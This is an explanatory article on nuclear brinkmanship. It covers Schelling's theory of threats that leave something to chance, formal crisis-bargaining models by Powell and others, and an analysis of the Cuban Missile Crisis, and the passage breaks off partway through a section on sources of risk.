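# Brinkmanship and the deliberate manipulation of shared catastrophic risk

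## What is brinkmanship, and why would anyone believe a threat to destroy both sides?

Brinkmanship means deliberately raising a danger shared with an opponent to make the opponent concede. The classic setting is a confrontation between nuclear powers. One government takes a step that makes war somewhat more likely, and lets the other side know that the danger will fall once it gives way. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic of such threats around 1960, and most later writing on the subject starts from his account.

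The word "brinkmanship" is older than the theory. In January 1956 *Life* magazine printed an interview with John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's Secretary of State, who claimed that American threats of nuclear war had kept the peace three times, over Korea, Indochina and Taiwan. He called getting "to the verge without getting into the war" a necessary art. The Democratic politician Adlai Stevenson replied that Dulles was playing "Russian roulette with the life of our nation", as Time's *Uproar Over a Brink* reported that month. In a speech on February 25, Stevenson mocked Dulles again for "boasting of his brinkmanship". Joshua Pollack's *Thomas Schelling* (Arms Control Wonk, 2017) traces the word to that speech. In all three of Dulles's cases the opponent was China, which had no nuclear weapons at the time. Schelling took up the harder question of how such a threat could work against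 a country able to retaliate with its own nuclear weapons.

### The credibility problem

A state has a second-strike capability when it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. When two opponents both have this capability, neither can start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself. If one threatens to start one, the other has good reason to hold firm, because it expects its opponent not to carry out the threat.

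A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener. In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling observes that people on busy streets stop trucks by walking out in front of them, although a collision would hurt the pedestrian far more than the driver. In his view, the Western powers stayed out of Hungary in 1956 because they thought the Soviet Union likely enough to fight, although they did not suppose that a war would hurt them more than it would hurt the Soviet bloc. The threatener's difficulty is usually in being believed. Schelling writes that nobody seems to doubt that federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether American troops would defend France.

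How believable a threat is depends on its purpose. Deterrence uses a threat to stop an opponent from acting. Compellence, a term Schelling coined, uses a threat to make an opponent act, or undo something already done. He explains the difference with two cars. If I park across your road, I need only sit there, and you decide whether to collide. If you want to make me move, you have to drive at me so fast that you can no longer stop and only I can prevent the crash. Dulles called all three of his threats deterrence, but in Korea and the Taiwan Strait, as Arms Control Wonk points out, the United States was trying to make China stop fighting, which is compellence.

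Crisis bargaining is negotiation by threats and risky moves while war or some other disaster is possible. Resolve is how much risk or loss a side will accept before it gives way.

One way to make a threat believable is to destroy one's own alternatives. A soldier with a bridge behind him may run, and the enemy may advance in the hope that he will. If he burns the bridge, the enemy faces a man who can only fight. The Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek did something similar by moving a large part of his best troops to the island of Quemoy, from which they could hardly withdraw under fire. This committed him to fight for the island and probably committed the United States to help him. American troops in Europe had the same purpose, acting as a "trip wire" that would bring the United States into any European war whether or not it wanted to join.

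Another remedy is a reputation for recklessness. Schelling gives the example of a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, whom the London police leave alone because he carries explosives and they believe he would blow himself up. Schelling accepts that such a reputation has some value, but he doubts that a government that has to look responsible in its foreign policy can keep one up for long.

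Burning bridges, or removing one's own option to retreat, also has limits. It suits a side that wants to stay where it is. A side that wants its opponent to move must usually begin the punishment to commit itself to it, and nobody can sensibly begin a punishment that is certain to end in catastrophe. Even when the aim is only to deter, a commitment to all-out war leaves no room for mistakes. If the opponent misreads the warning or cannot control its own allies or commanders, the side that made the threat must either go to war or let the threat lose its force.

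### Leaving something to chance

A government that says only that it *may* go to war usually fails to make its threat believable, as Schelling (1980) explains in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. By saying that it may act, the government admits that it may not, and so that it still has a choice. The opponent will then expect it to choose survival when the time comes.

Schelling's solution is a threat whose outcome the threatener does not fully control, which he calls "the threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener warns that war may follow and that even it cannot be sure of preventing war. The uncertainty has to come from something outside the threatener's control: an accident, a false alarm, the act of a third party, or a decision process that works imperfectly under pressure. The opponent only has to believe that a government would accept a small chance of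 its own destruction, which is far easier to believe than that it would choose destruction outright.

In "The Manipulation of Risk", a later chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling illustrates the point with two mountain climbers roped together, one of whom wants to frighten the other. If the cliff edge is clearly visible, the footing is firm, and there is no wind or dizziness, he can't frighten his partner by walking up to the edge, because his partner knows he won't jump. But if there are loose stones and gusts of wind, a climber who goes near the edge may fall by accident and pull his partner down with him. Schelling therefore describes the brink as a curved slope that steepens towards the chasm, rather than a sharp edge where one can stand safely and decide whether to leap. The slope is so irregular that neither the person standing on it nor the onlookers can tell how much riskier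 the next step will be.

The same chapter describes two versions of a modified chess game. Schelling adds a fourth result to win, loss and draw, called disaster, which leaves both players worse off than an ordinary defeat. In the first version, disaster follows automatically whenever one player has a knight across the centre line while the other has a queen across it. Competent players will never end a game this way, since one of them would have to make the fatal move knowingly, but the rule still affects how they play. If White gets a queen across first, Black must keep both knights on Black's own side of the board. The threat is so effective that nobody ever carries it out, and the advantage goes to whoever crosses first and leaves the other player with the last chance to avoid disaster.

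Schelling then changes one rule. When both pieces are across the line, the referee rolls a die. A one brings disaster for both players. On any other number play continues, and the referee rolls again after the next move if the pieces are still there. Black, finding White's queen already across, may now send a knight over, accept a one-in-six chance of disaster, and count on White to withdraw the queen before the next roll. Under the automatic rule, the same move would have made disaster certain. The new rule therefore lets a player challenge a position that no one could safely challenge before, but it also means that some games will end in a disaster neither player chose. If both pieces stay where they are, the chance of disaster within four rolls is slightly more than half.

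The two rules correspond to two ways of understanding the troops in Europe. On the usual view, they are a trip wire that either sets off general war or fails to. Schelling instead proposes a series of wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the daily probability of general war rises as the enemy moves from one to the next. As in a minefield, an advancing army could take many safe steps without knowing whether the next would be safe. Because there is no fixed line at which war begins, the enemy cannot learn exactly how far it can safely go.

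Schelling argues that a small force can deter a Soviet attack even when the defender expects to lose locally, because the fighting threatens the attacker with both direct losses and a greater chance that the war will get out of hand. Limited war therefore has a purpose beyond holding off the attack or forcing the Soviet Union to decide whether to enlarge the war. Threatening a risk of all-out war is also less dangerous than threatening certain war if the enemy is not deterred. If a government threatens a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and the enemy goes ahead anyway, the government has nineteen chances in twenty of escaping it. Had it threatened certain war, it would have had to carry out the threat or be exposed as a bluffer. Schelling concedes that reducing the danger to oneself also reduces it for the enemy, and that too much safety may spoil the threat.

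A government creates the danger by doing something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control, such as breaching a limit that both sides had observed, bringing in new weapons, or taking on a headstrong ally. Announcing that it was two per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is seven per cent ready today would not be enough. Schelling thought the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky and because the Communist powers could raise or lower the risk by their response. He gives no evidence from Soviet decisions to support this opinion.

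Schelling's argument depends on the claim that governments can stumble into a war they do not want. A decision made quickly in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, which studies are finished, or how an officer uses authority that a president has delegated to him. In October 1962, President Kennedy declared that any nuclear missile launched from Cuba would bring a full retaliatory response on the Soviet Union, which conflicted with his own policy of proportionate response. Yet Schelling argues that even if Kennedy had promised moderation, a single warhead could still have set off general war, since even a responsible government cannot guarantee its own restraint. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott 2023) includes failures of self-control alongside accidents among the sources of this danger, while other writers object that leaders keep more control than the theory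 allows.

### A danger that begins at once

Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), restating Schelling, describe a threat as a rule for responding to the other player with an action that would hurt both. An ordinary deterrent threat does no harm if it works, because the other player complies and the action never takes place. A prudent strategist still keeps the threat small, because it can fail or be carried out by accident. Without that possibility of error, there would seem to be no upper limit on how terrible the threatened action could be.

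The pressure to keep the risk small is much greater in compellence, where the danger begins before the opponent has done anything. In Schelling's example of a rowing boat, nobody believes the threat "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both." Rocking the boat until it might tip is more persuasive, but only if it really might tip. Creating a risk lets someone act on a threat that is too large to carry out in full. Schelling suggests that a one per cent risk of enormous disaster for each week of defiance is roughly comparable to a steady weekly loss equal to one per cent of that disaster. But the risk accumulates, and if it stays at one per cent a week, the chance of catastrophe over a year of defiance is about 41 per cent.

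He also imagines an ideal instrument, a small black box containing a roulette wheel and a device certain to provoke total war. The wheel spins once a day at odds the Russians know. The box stops only when they comply, and its owner cannot switch it off. The owner wants low odds because the box might go off on the first day, before the Russians have had time to comply. Excessive punishment is merely superfluous in a deterrent threat, but it can defeat the purpose of this one, so only the version with a small probability makes sense.

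In a less fanciful case, a European country with a few nuclear weapons demands that the Soviet Union leave Hungary and threatens a direct attack, which the Soviet government ignores. The country then begins sending one missile a day over Soviet territory, each with a random device that may detonate its warhead. It never says that it will start a general war, but with warheads occasionally exploding and the Soviet Union responding as it feels it must, neither side can be confident of avoiding one. The danger continues until the Soviet Union leaves Hungary, so it has a reason to leave quickly.

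Brinkmanship carries risk even when it works. A government that wins a concession has still exposed itself and everyone else to, say, ten days of danger. A good outcome also doesn't show that the danger was slight. Schelling compares it to surviving one round of Russian roulette, after which the player has learned nothing about how safe the next round will be. Likewise, the three crises that Dulles boasted of getting through without a war could each have carried a considerable risk.

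### When a shared danger becomes leverage

Brinkmanship is the policy of deliberately raising the chance of accidental war so that the other side will give way. Governments usually try to keep that chance as low as they can. They sometimes accept a higher chance as a by-product of other decisions, such as putting missiles on alert because they fear an attack, but this is not brinkmanship because they are not raising the risk to make the other side give way.

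From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a government is using a risk as leverage or only accepting it as a by-product of its policy. The same alert might be a precaution or intimidation, and the opponent may back down in either case, because the danger frightens him whatever the motive. Schelling notes that a country can pose a threat of this kind without realising it. A government that had accepted the risk as a by-product would gladly remove it even if it gained nothing in return, while one using the risk as leverage would refuse because it would lose its means of pressure.

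Schelling never drew up a list of requirements, but his argument yields four conditions for leverage:

1. An actor raises a shared danger, or refuses to lower one that already exists.
2. The other side can see the danger.
3. A concession by the other side would lower the danger.
4. The actor wants that concession.

His definition of brinkmanship includes a "recognizable risk of war". Even a deadly danger cannot persuade the other side unless they notice it and believe it is real, which is why the owner of the black box tells the Russians the odds.

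Threateners most easily neglect the condition that conceding must bring relief. Schelling insists that every coercive threat needs a matching assurance. "One more step and I shoot" gives a person a choice only if he trusts that he will be safe if he stands still. Compellent threats make such trust difficult, since a party that retreats a mile may fear a demand for a second. The pressure must also be able to stop, because a danger that continues whatever the opponent does gives him no reason to concede. Finally, the opponent must be able to meet the demand in time. Schelling's example of a useless threat is one to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Russians are out by next month.

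An actor who meets all four conditions can pressure the opponent, but the opponent may not yield. If the actor can still call off the risky action, the opponent may stand firm and wait for the actor to back down. Schelling calls this a war of nerves. He thought it could still be worth starting, because an opponent who would have won by default if nobody had acted now has to outlast the actor.

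## How does each side decide how much risk to take?

A government in a brinkmanship crisis must keep deciding whether to hold firm a little longer or give way. Its decision depends on how much it wants to win, how bad a disaster would be, and how likely it thinks its opponent is to concede.

### One more round

Let conceding be worth 0, winning *v* and disaster −*d*. If a side holds firm for one more round, disaster follows with probability *r*. If no disaster occurs, the rival concedes with probability *c*. If the rival also holds firm, the side can still concede afterwards and get 0.

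To win, the side must escape disaster and then see the rival concede, which has a probability of (1 − r)c. Its expected gain is therefore (1 − r)cv, and its expected loss is rd. Holding firm pays if

(1 − r)cv > rd

Solving for r gives the limit below which the risk is worth running:

r < cv / (cv + d)

Suppose a disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good (v = 1, d = 10), and the rival has an even chance of conceding (c = 0.5). The side should then hold firm only if the risk is below 0.5/10.5, or about 4.8 per cent. If disaster is only five times as bad, the limit rises to 0.5/5.5, or about 9.1 per cent.

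When governments with these two limits face each other, both hold firm at a risk of 3 per cent a round, and both would rather concede at 12 per cent. At 7 per cent, the government that fears disaster less still wants to go on, but its opponent wants to stop. The less fearful government can therefore win by raising the risk to 7 per cent, provided it can control the danger that precisely. Its advantage grows once both governments understand this. If the less fearful government becomes certain that its opponent will concede, it will accept a risk of up to 16.7 per cent, while an opponent that sees only a one in ten chance of winning will accept no more than about 1 per cent.

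The most risk a side will accept depends only on the ratio of d, the harm from disaster, to v, the value of winning, so doubling v raises that limit exactly as much as halving d. A government that isn't reckless can still have the advantage because it cares more about the issue in dispute.

The limit applies to one round, and small risks add up. At the odds in Schelling's chess game, one in six per turn, the chance of disaster over three turns is 1 − (5/6)³, or about 42 per cent. Even at 4 per cent a round, which is below the first government's limit, the total risk over ten rounds is about 34 per cent. A government that would never have accepted a 34 per cent risk at the outset can end up taking it through ten decisions that each looked worthwhile, because conceding cannot undo the risks it has already taken. It would have to keep believing, though, that a rival who has refused nine times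 is still as likely as not to give way.

### Chicken

Game theorists usually introduce this kind of contest with the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who swerves while the other goes straight loses face. If neither swerves, both die. Each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other, swerving if the other goes straight and going straight if the other swerves.

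The game therefore has two equilibria, which are outcomes where neither player could do better by changing only his own choice. The first driver wins in one and the second wins in the other, and the rules favour neither. Each driver wants to convince the other that he can no longer swerve, which is why an army can win a standoff by burning the bridge behind it.

In the game of Chicken, each player decides once and a crash is certain if both go straight, whereas in a nuclear crisis each side can reconsider many times and holding firm brings only a chance of disaster. Dixit and colleagues therefore describe brinkmanship as a dynamic form of Chicken, or a war of attrition, in which each side decides how long to hang on and both are in danger until one gives up. They model the Cuban missile crisis numerically this way because they think the usual picture, in which one side threatens and the other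 responds, is too simple.

Each side can also learn about the other over repeated rounds. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be stubborn or wavering. A stubborn rival never concedes, and a wavering one has a one in two chance of conceding in each round. The chance that the rival will concede is therefore one in four in the first round. It falls to one in six after one refusal and one in ten after two, because each refusal makes it more likely that the rival is stubborn. With v = 1 and d = 10, the highest risk worth running in a round falls from 2.4 per cent to 1.6 per cent and then to 1 per cent. If every round carries a risk of 1.5 per cent, the government should hold firm for two rounds and concede if the rival has refused both times, having run a total risk of about 3 per cent.

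In this example, the rival's behaviour is fixed. A real rival makes the same calculation about the government, and how long each side should hold out depends on how long it expects the other to hold out.

### Bidding with risk

The political scientist Robert Powell built a series of models in which both sides face this problem at once. In *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, Powell (1987) treated a crisis under mutual assured destruction (MAD) as bargaining in which a state lacks some information about its opponent. He used the model to give a firmer basis to the ideas of resolve and "critical risk", the greatest danger a side will accept rather than yield. He developed the same approach in his 1990 book, in the chapter *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship*, which starts from Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance".

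*Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell 2003) gives the version that is easiest to follow. A crisis grows more dangerous the longer it lasts, and the probability that it has gone out of control by time t is p(t). Each state decides only how long to stay in. The crisis can end in three ways for a state: it prevails and gains w, it submits and loses s, or events go out of control and it loses d. These values stay the same throughout.

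Powell defines a state's resolve as the largest risk it would run if running that risk were sure to bring victory. A risk of r is acceptable if w(1 − r) − dr is at least −s, which gives

R = (w + s) / (w + d)

If a state would lose nothing by submitting, this is the earlier limit with c set to 1. A state with w = 1 and d = 10 then has a resolve of 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If it would lose as much by submitting as it would gain by winning, its resolve doubles to about 18 per cent. A state that expects submission to bring humiliation or a loss of territory will therefore run more risk than one that would lose little by backing down.

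If both states know which of them is more resolute, there is no crisis, even if neither knows the exact levels of resolve. The less resolute state knows that its opponent would outlast it however hard it pushed, so it backs down immediately rather than face pointless danger first. A crisis begins when each state thinks it may well be the more resolute. As the crisis continues, each learns that the other is tougher than it had supposed, until one decides that the danger is too great and its chance of winning too small.

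Powell compares this to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The state willing to run more risk wins, but both states run only as much risk as the loser would accept, because the crisis stops when the loser quits. If one state would stay until the danger reached 5 per cent and the other only until it reached 2 per cent, both run a 2 per cent risk. Economists call this an all-pay, second-price auction because both bidders pay the second-highest bid. Since the loser runs this risk too, a state that is sure to lose does best not to bid at all.

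When it is unclear which state is more resolute, each must weigh the fact that holding out longer raises both its chance of winning and the chance of disaster. It should stay in until holding out slightly longer would add as much expected loss as expected gain. In equilibrium, each state's plan is the best reply to the other's, given its own resolve and what it believes about its opponent's. A state takes more risk if it is more resolute or if its opponent believes it is resolute, and less if it believes its opponent is resolute.

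States in this model run much less risk than they would accept for a certain victory. In Powell's illustration, each state believes there is a fifty-fifty chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent, because running more would only somewhat improve the chance that the opponent quits. Governments' caution in a crisis is therefore not evidence against the theory. Richard Betts, in a study of nuclear crises, described Schelling's strategy as "risk-maximizing". Powell replies that states in the model are very reluctant to raise the danger and do so because they are even more reluctant to lose.

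The total danger is greatest when the balance of resolve is hardest to judge. In another of Powell's illustrations, one state at first seems almost certainly weak, and there is little risk because everyone can see who would win. The danger rises as that state comes to seem tougher, then falls once it seems clearly tougher than its opponent.

Powell applies the model to a confrontation between the United States and a small nuclear state. He expects the United States to hold back from overthrowing such a state's government, because the regime cares far more about surviving than the United States cares about removing it. In his analysis, a national missile defence would increase American resolve by reducing the harm the United States expects if a crisis goes wrong. The smaller state would become somewhat more likely to back down, but the United States would also press harder. Powell concludes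 that unless the defence were extremely effective, it would probably raise both the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States and the risk of a weapon getting through.

Under the one-round formula, reducing the harm from a disaster does not necessarily make the situation safer, because a side will tolerate more risk. Halving the harm, d, from 10 to 5 nearly doubles the tolerable risk, r, so the expected loss at the limit, r times d, falls only from 0.48 to 0.45.

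### Why the more resolute side can lose

If two states have the same reputation, the more resolute one bids more in Powell's auction and wins, unless disaster comes first. But bids also depend on what each state believes about the other's resolve. A resolute state with a reputation for weakness may quit before a less resolute opponent with a fearsome reputation, because the opponent expects it to quit early and holds on, while the resolute state expects a long contest.

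*Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988) models a crisis as a sequence of moves in which neither state knows the other's resolve. In this model, the state with the greatest resolve may not prevail. As a state's resolve increases, it may even become less likely to prevail, and it may do worse on average. Powell concluded that calling brinkmanship a contest of resolve is misleading, although he still used the description in 2003.

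A single game of Chicken shows how resolve can be a handicap. Besides the two equilibria in which one driver always wins, there is a third in which both choose at random, each going straight just often enough to make the other indifferent between the two choices. Suppose winning is worth 1 to both drivers, and a crash is worth −10 to a cautious driver and −5 to a bold one. The bold driver is indifferent when the cautious driver goes straight one time in six, and the cautious driver is indifferent when the bold driver goes straight one time in eleven. The cautious driver therefore goes straight more often in this equilibrium, and wins about 15 per cent of the time against the bold driver's 8 per cent. The equilibrium is fragile because neither driver has a positive reason to keep to exactly those odds. Powell's states play a longer game with less information, so the example shows only that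 such a reversal is possible.

Powell also found in 1988 that reducing misperception may make a crisis less stable. His later auction model suggests one way this could happen. A state that stays out of a crisis because it wrongly thinks it is hopelessly outmatched may enter one when it learns the truth. Two other results go against common advice. Giving a potential challenger a larger stake in the status quo may not make a challenge less likely, and crises are less likely over severe conflicts of interest than over milder ones.

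### Does a faster-growing danger help?

Nalebuff (1986), in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*, showed that in a model of this kind, a government that makes the danger rise faster in the hope of winning does not change the total risk in equilibrium, because both sides drop out sooner. He called this the neutrality of escalation. Powell explains that states care about risk and not about time. A state willing to run a total risk of 3 per cent will stay for about three days when the danger grows by one percentage point a day, and for about one day when it grows by three.

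The result depends on both states being able to leave at the level of danger they have chosen. If the danger jumps from nothing to 10 per cent in a single step, a state willing to run a 3 per cent risk cannot stop there. It must stay out or accept more risk than it wanted. Neutrality also assumes that the speed of the crisis is set in advance. Powell's states cannot change that speed once they are in the crisis, and he notes that letting them do so would complicate the mathematics enormously. He thinks this change to the model might explain an idea that many analysts of nuclear strategy rejected, that a state expecting to win at one level of fighting gains an advantage there. Such a state would want to keep the fighting at that level and reduce the risk of losing control.

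### Risk or punishment

All these models need a source of danger. In a 1985 article, Powell separated two accounts of nuclear coercion, which Pauly and McDermott call the risk model and the punishment model. In the risk model, which is Schelling's, leaders do not fully control escalation, and coercion carries a small chance of an unlimited loss. In the punishment model, leaders fully control escalation. They inflict certain but limited harm, for example by striking one city, and threaten more until the opponent gives way.

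Powell argued that if both sides' nuclear forces can survive an attack and both sets of leaders are rational, limited attacks will stay limited, because nobody will take the final step to mutual destruction. The risk r is then zero, so Schelling's threat to leave something to chance would work only if an accident or an irrational decision could start the larger war. Pauly and McDermott reply that leaders who keep control may still escalate out of anger or fear, so deliberate choice and chance can coexist.

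This is a serious problem for the risk model, which depends entirely on r. Powell nevertheless based his later work on the model. In 2003 he acknowledged that Schelling had offered no systematic evidence that events could run out of control in the way his theory required, but thought that research on accidents and on the command of nuclear forces had since supplied much of it.

### Where military power comes in

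In the models so far, a state wins because it will run more risk, and the size of its army hardly matters. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, observed that this was largely an assumption and seemed not to fit some actual crises, in which leaders had to trade power against risk. A larger force may improve the chance of winning locally, but using it also makes nuclear war more likely. Powell therefore let the challenger in his model choose how much force to bring.

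In an invented example, a challenger with v = 1 and d = 5 can send a small force, with a 30 per cent chance of making the defender concede and a 1 per cent risk of disaster, or a large one, with a 60 per cent chance and a 4 per cent risk. By the one-round formula, the small force is worth about 0.25 and the large one about 0.38, so the challenger sends the large force. If the defender is more determined and half as likely to concede in either case, the values fall to about 0.10 for the small force and 0.09 for the large one. The small force is now the better choice, because the large one adds the same extra risk as before but raises the chance of a concession by only 15 percentage points instead of 30.

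This agrees with one of Powell's main results, that the challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. Nuclear danger can therefore restrain a challenger with a strong army even when nobody expects the defender to win on the battlefield.

Later work addresses the same trade-off. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent with conventional forces only if, among other things, it has a limited option that can succeed militarily without escalating to the level it wants to avoid. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025) models a conventional war between two states that may turn nuclear by accident. A large force that wins in two days may be less dangerous than a small one that fights for two months, because there is less time for something to go wrong. Powell's assumption that more force always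 brings more risk would then be wrong, and a challenger would not have to choose between power and safety.

### Numbers the models cannot supply

In these models each side knows what winning, submitting and disaster are worth to it, and chooses the best course given its beliefs. Powell keeps these values fixed because letting them vary makes the game much harder to solve. In a real crisis the values may well change. A government that has made public promises or lost soldiers may find submitting worse in the second week than in the first, and its resolve will then rise along with the danger.

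A greater difficulty is that nobody knows the sizes of c, d and r. With v fixed at 1, the highest risk worth running for one round is:

| Chance that the rival concedes (c) | d = 5 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 15.3% | 8.3% | 0.9% |

None of these inputs is absurd, yet the largest answer is about 150 times the smallest.

The value of c depends on what the rival's leaders are thinking, and they have reason to seem more determined than they are. Powell represents each state's beliefs by a probability distribution, but a real government has to estimate that distribution itself. He describes the numbers behind his illustrations, including the 1.5 per cent, as only "suggestive".

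For d, one can at least estimate casualties. Powell cites an estimate by Steve Fetter that a 20-kiloton weapon dropped on a sparsely populated city without civil defence would kill 40,000 people and injure another 40,000. But d measures how bad this would be compared with winning the dispute, which can't be determined from casualty figures. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, thought that a decision leading to even one bomb on one city would be a "catastrophic blunder", which suggests a very large d. Other leaders may see it differently, and an opponent has to guess how they see it.

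No crisis between nuclear powers has ended in nuclear war but, as in Schelling's comparison with Russian roulette, we can infer little about r from having survived. With twenty crises that each carried a 3 per cent chance of nuclear war, the chance of getting through them all would still be about 54 per cent. Powell also warns against relying on the Cold War because the calm of its later decades may have come from a balance of resolve that the crises over Berlin and Cuba had made clear. Two new opponents would have no such history to go by.

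## Who controls the danger once it has been raised?

The models in the previous section represent the risk of disaster as a number. In a real crisis, the risk depends partly on what pilots, ships' captains and local commanders do, and leaders have imperfect control over them. The best-documented example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962.

### The quarantine as a risky step

In the late summer of 1962, the Soviet Union began installing nuclear missiles in Cuba that could reach Washington and most other large American cities. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on October 14 and 15. President Kennedy saw the evidence on the 16th and called together a group of advisers, later known as ExComm, who at first seriously discussed only air strikes and invasion. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara suggested a naval blockade, and on October 20 the group voted eleven to six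 for it over an air strike. Kennedy announced it two days later and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. He called it a "quarantine" because a blockade would have required a declaration of war.

Stopping ships could not remove missiles already in Cuba. Dixit and colleagues see the quarantine as a small step that was unlikely to start a nuclear war at once but set off a process that Kennedy did not fully control. The longer Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev held out, the more likely it became that someone at sea would blunder or that Kennedy would have to give in to advisers who wanted an attack. Khrushchev could end the danger by withdrawing the missiles.

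Kennedy also tried to limit the danger. He wanted the Navy to form its line close to Cuba, which would give Moscow time to think, and to cripple rather than sink any ship that defied it. According to the political scientist Graham Allison, the Navy mostly followed its standard procedures despite McNamara's explicit instructions. Still, it was gentle with the ships it met, letting a tanker through unboarded and giving the freighter *Marucla* only a cursory inspection.

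This restraint made an accident less likely, but it also weakened the pressure to concede and seems to have encouraged Khrushchev. On October 26 he privately offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly asked the United States to also remove its own missiles from Turkey.

### Incidents that neither leader ordered

On Saturday, October 27, a U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. The American fighters that took off to meet it carried nuclear-tipped air-to-air missiles, as standard alert procedures required. Khrushchev responded only with a protest.

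On the same day, a Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba. The local commander had interpreted his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. Fidel Castro had told Cuban gunners to fire on all American planes overhead, and refused when the Soviet ambassador asked him to withdraw the order. Kennedy did not retaliate at once, but his government was planning an air strike for the following Monday or Tuesday, and his Treasury Secretary, Douglas Dillon, said they had only one more day.

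Near the quarantine line, American ships were challenging the Soviet submarine B-59 without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Accounts of what happened differ. Vadim Orlov, a crew member, told a conference in Havana in 2002 that three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire, and that one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. In the historian Serhii Plokhy's 2021 account, the submarine had already surfaced at night when American aircraft dropped flares to photograph it. Its captain, thinking he was under attack, ordered a dive and had the torpedo prepared. A signal officer got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight, so Arkhipov was still outside when an American destroyer signalled an apology. Arkhipov told the captain, who cancelled the order.

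In Orlov's account, a rule requiring consent prevented the launch, whereas in Plokhy's, the launch was avoided only because a man got stuck at the right moment. Either way, the torpedo gave Moscow no leverage, because the Americans did not know it was there.

On October 28, Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and had privately offered to remove the missiles in Turkey later, provided the Soviet government kept the offer secret. It is hard to say how much Saturday's incidents contributed to Khrushchev's decision. The Presidium, the top Soviet decision-making body, had decided on October 22 not to let the crisis lead to war. By the 25th it was willing to exchange the missiles for a promise not to invade, but wanted to look for a better deal. The growing danger may have cut that search short without changing the basic decision to withdraw.

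### A numerical model of the thirteen days

Allison concluded that game theory could not explain the crisis, because much of what happened came from bureaucratic routine and internal politics. Dixit and colleagues reply that the crisis was a game with many players. Each government was a coalition of people with different aims and information, so a leader could credibly warn that he might lose control.

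Their numerical model again reduces the crisis to two players, but keeps the loss of control as a daily risk that neither can change except by conceding. The game has thirteen steps, one for each day from October 16 to 28. On each day, both sides choose whether to concede or defy. If only one concedes, it loses L and the other gains W. If both concede, each gets 0. If both defy, war follows with that day's probability, and otherwise the game continues. Each side knows its own cost of war, C, but knows only that the other side's cost is equally likely to be any value between zero and a maximum.

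In a one-day version, suppose W and L are both 1, the maximum cost of war is 10, and war is certain if both sides defy. In equilibrium, a side concedes if its cost of war is above the square root of 10, about 3.16. Each side therefore defies about 32 per cent of the time, and both defy, causing war, 10 per cent of the time.

The thirteen-day version uses the same values for W, L and the maximum cost. About 10 per cent of possible governments on each side will never concede, because they would find losing worse than war. The daily risk of war starts at 1 per cent, reaches about 20 per cent in the middle of the crisis and rises sharply on October 26 and 27. It is 100 per cent on October 28, when American invasion plans would have taken effect if Khrushchev had not conceded.

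On each day, a government concedes if its cost of war is above that day's threshold, and those with the highest costs concede first. By the last two days, only governments with a cost below 1.8 remain, and more than half of these will never concede. The chance of a concession therefore falls sharply just as the danger is greatest.

With these inputs, the risk of war is close to 50 per cent on the Saturday and close to 60 per cent over the whole crisis. The 60 per cent figure seems to apply to a crisis that continues without a concession. The risk as seen from the first day would probably be much lower, because many governments would concede early. In the model, a government that conceded on October 22 would have a cost of about 4.3. Only about 43 per cent of possible governments on each side are tougher than such a government, so the chance that both sides are tougher is about 18 per cent.

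Dixit and colleagues found broadly similar results when they varied the maximum cost of war from 5 to 20. The daily risks matter much more, and they are guesses based on Kennedy's own estimates. He put the chance of war at 20 per cent on the day the quarantine began, and later at "between one out of three and even". Kennedy may well have meant the chance that the crisis as a whole would end in war. If so, using his figure as the risk for a single day counts the same danger several times. A 20 per cent risk on each of the four days from October 24 to 27 gives a 59 per cent chance of war over the whole period, while a daily risk of 1 per cent gives about 4 per cent.

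People involved in the crisis also disagreed widely about the chance of war. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior adviser, and his immediate superiors put it between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. Ellsberg later learned how much control the leaders had been losing and decided that the higher estimates had been right. Dixit and colleagues call their results only "rough indicators". The 60 per cent figure is best read as what follows if Kennedy's fears were justified, so it cannot show that they were.

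The model also does not establish why the two sides held out so long. Both may have been unusually willing to risk war, or, as Dixit and colleagues acknowledge, both may have underestimated the danger until the last two days. If they underestimated it, they were running a risk they had never agreed to.

### Chance and choice

Schelling held that the uncertainty in a nuclear threat had to come from something the threatener did not control. Pauly and McDermott object that someone still has to decide what to do after an accident. After the U-2 was shot down, Kennedy still had to choose whether to strike back. Even if a nuclear weapon went off by accident, there would be no nuclear war unless the other side responded with nuclear weapons. They therefore replace Schelling's slippery slope with a cliff broken by ledges. A climber who slips may land on a ledge, hurt but still able to choose between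 climbing back up and going further down.

On one view, chance gives a government leverage because nobody can be sure what a frightened or angry person will choose. On this view, the risk has three sources.

Accidents include mechanical failures, misaimed warning shots and planes that stray off course. Leaders can make accidents more likely by putting forces on alert or sending them close to the enemy, but someone still has to decide how to respond when one happens.

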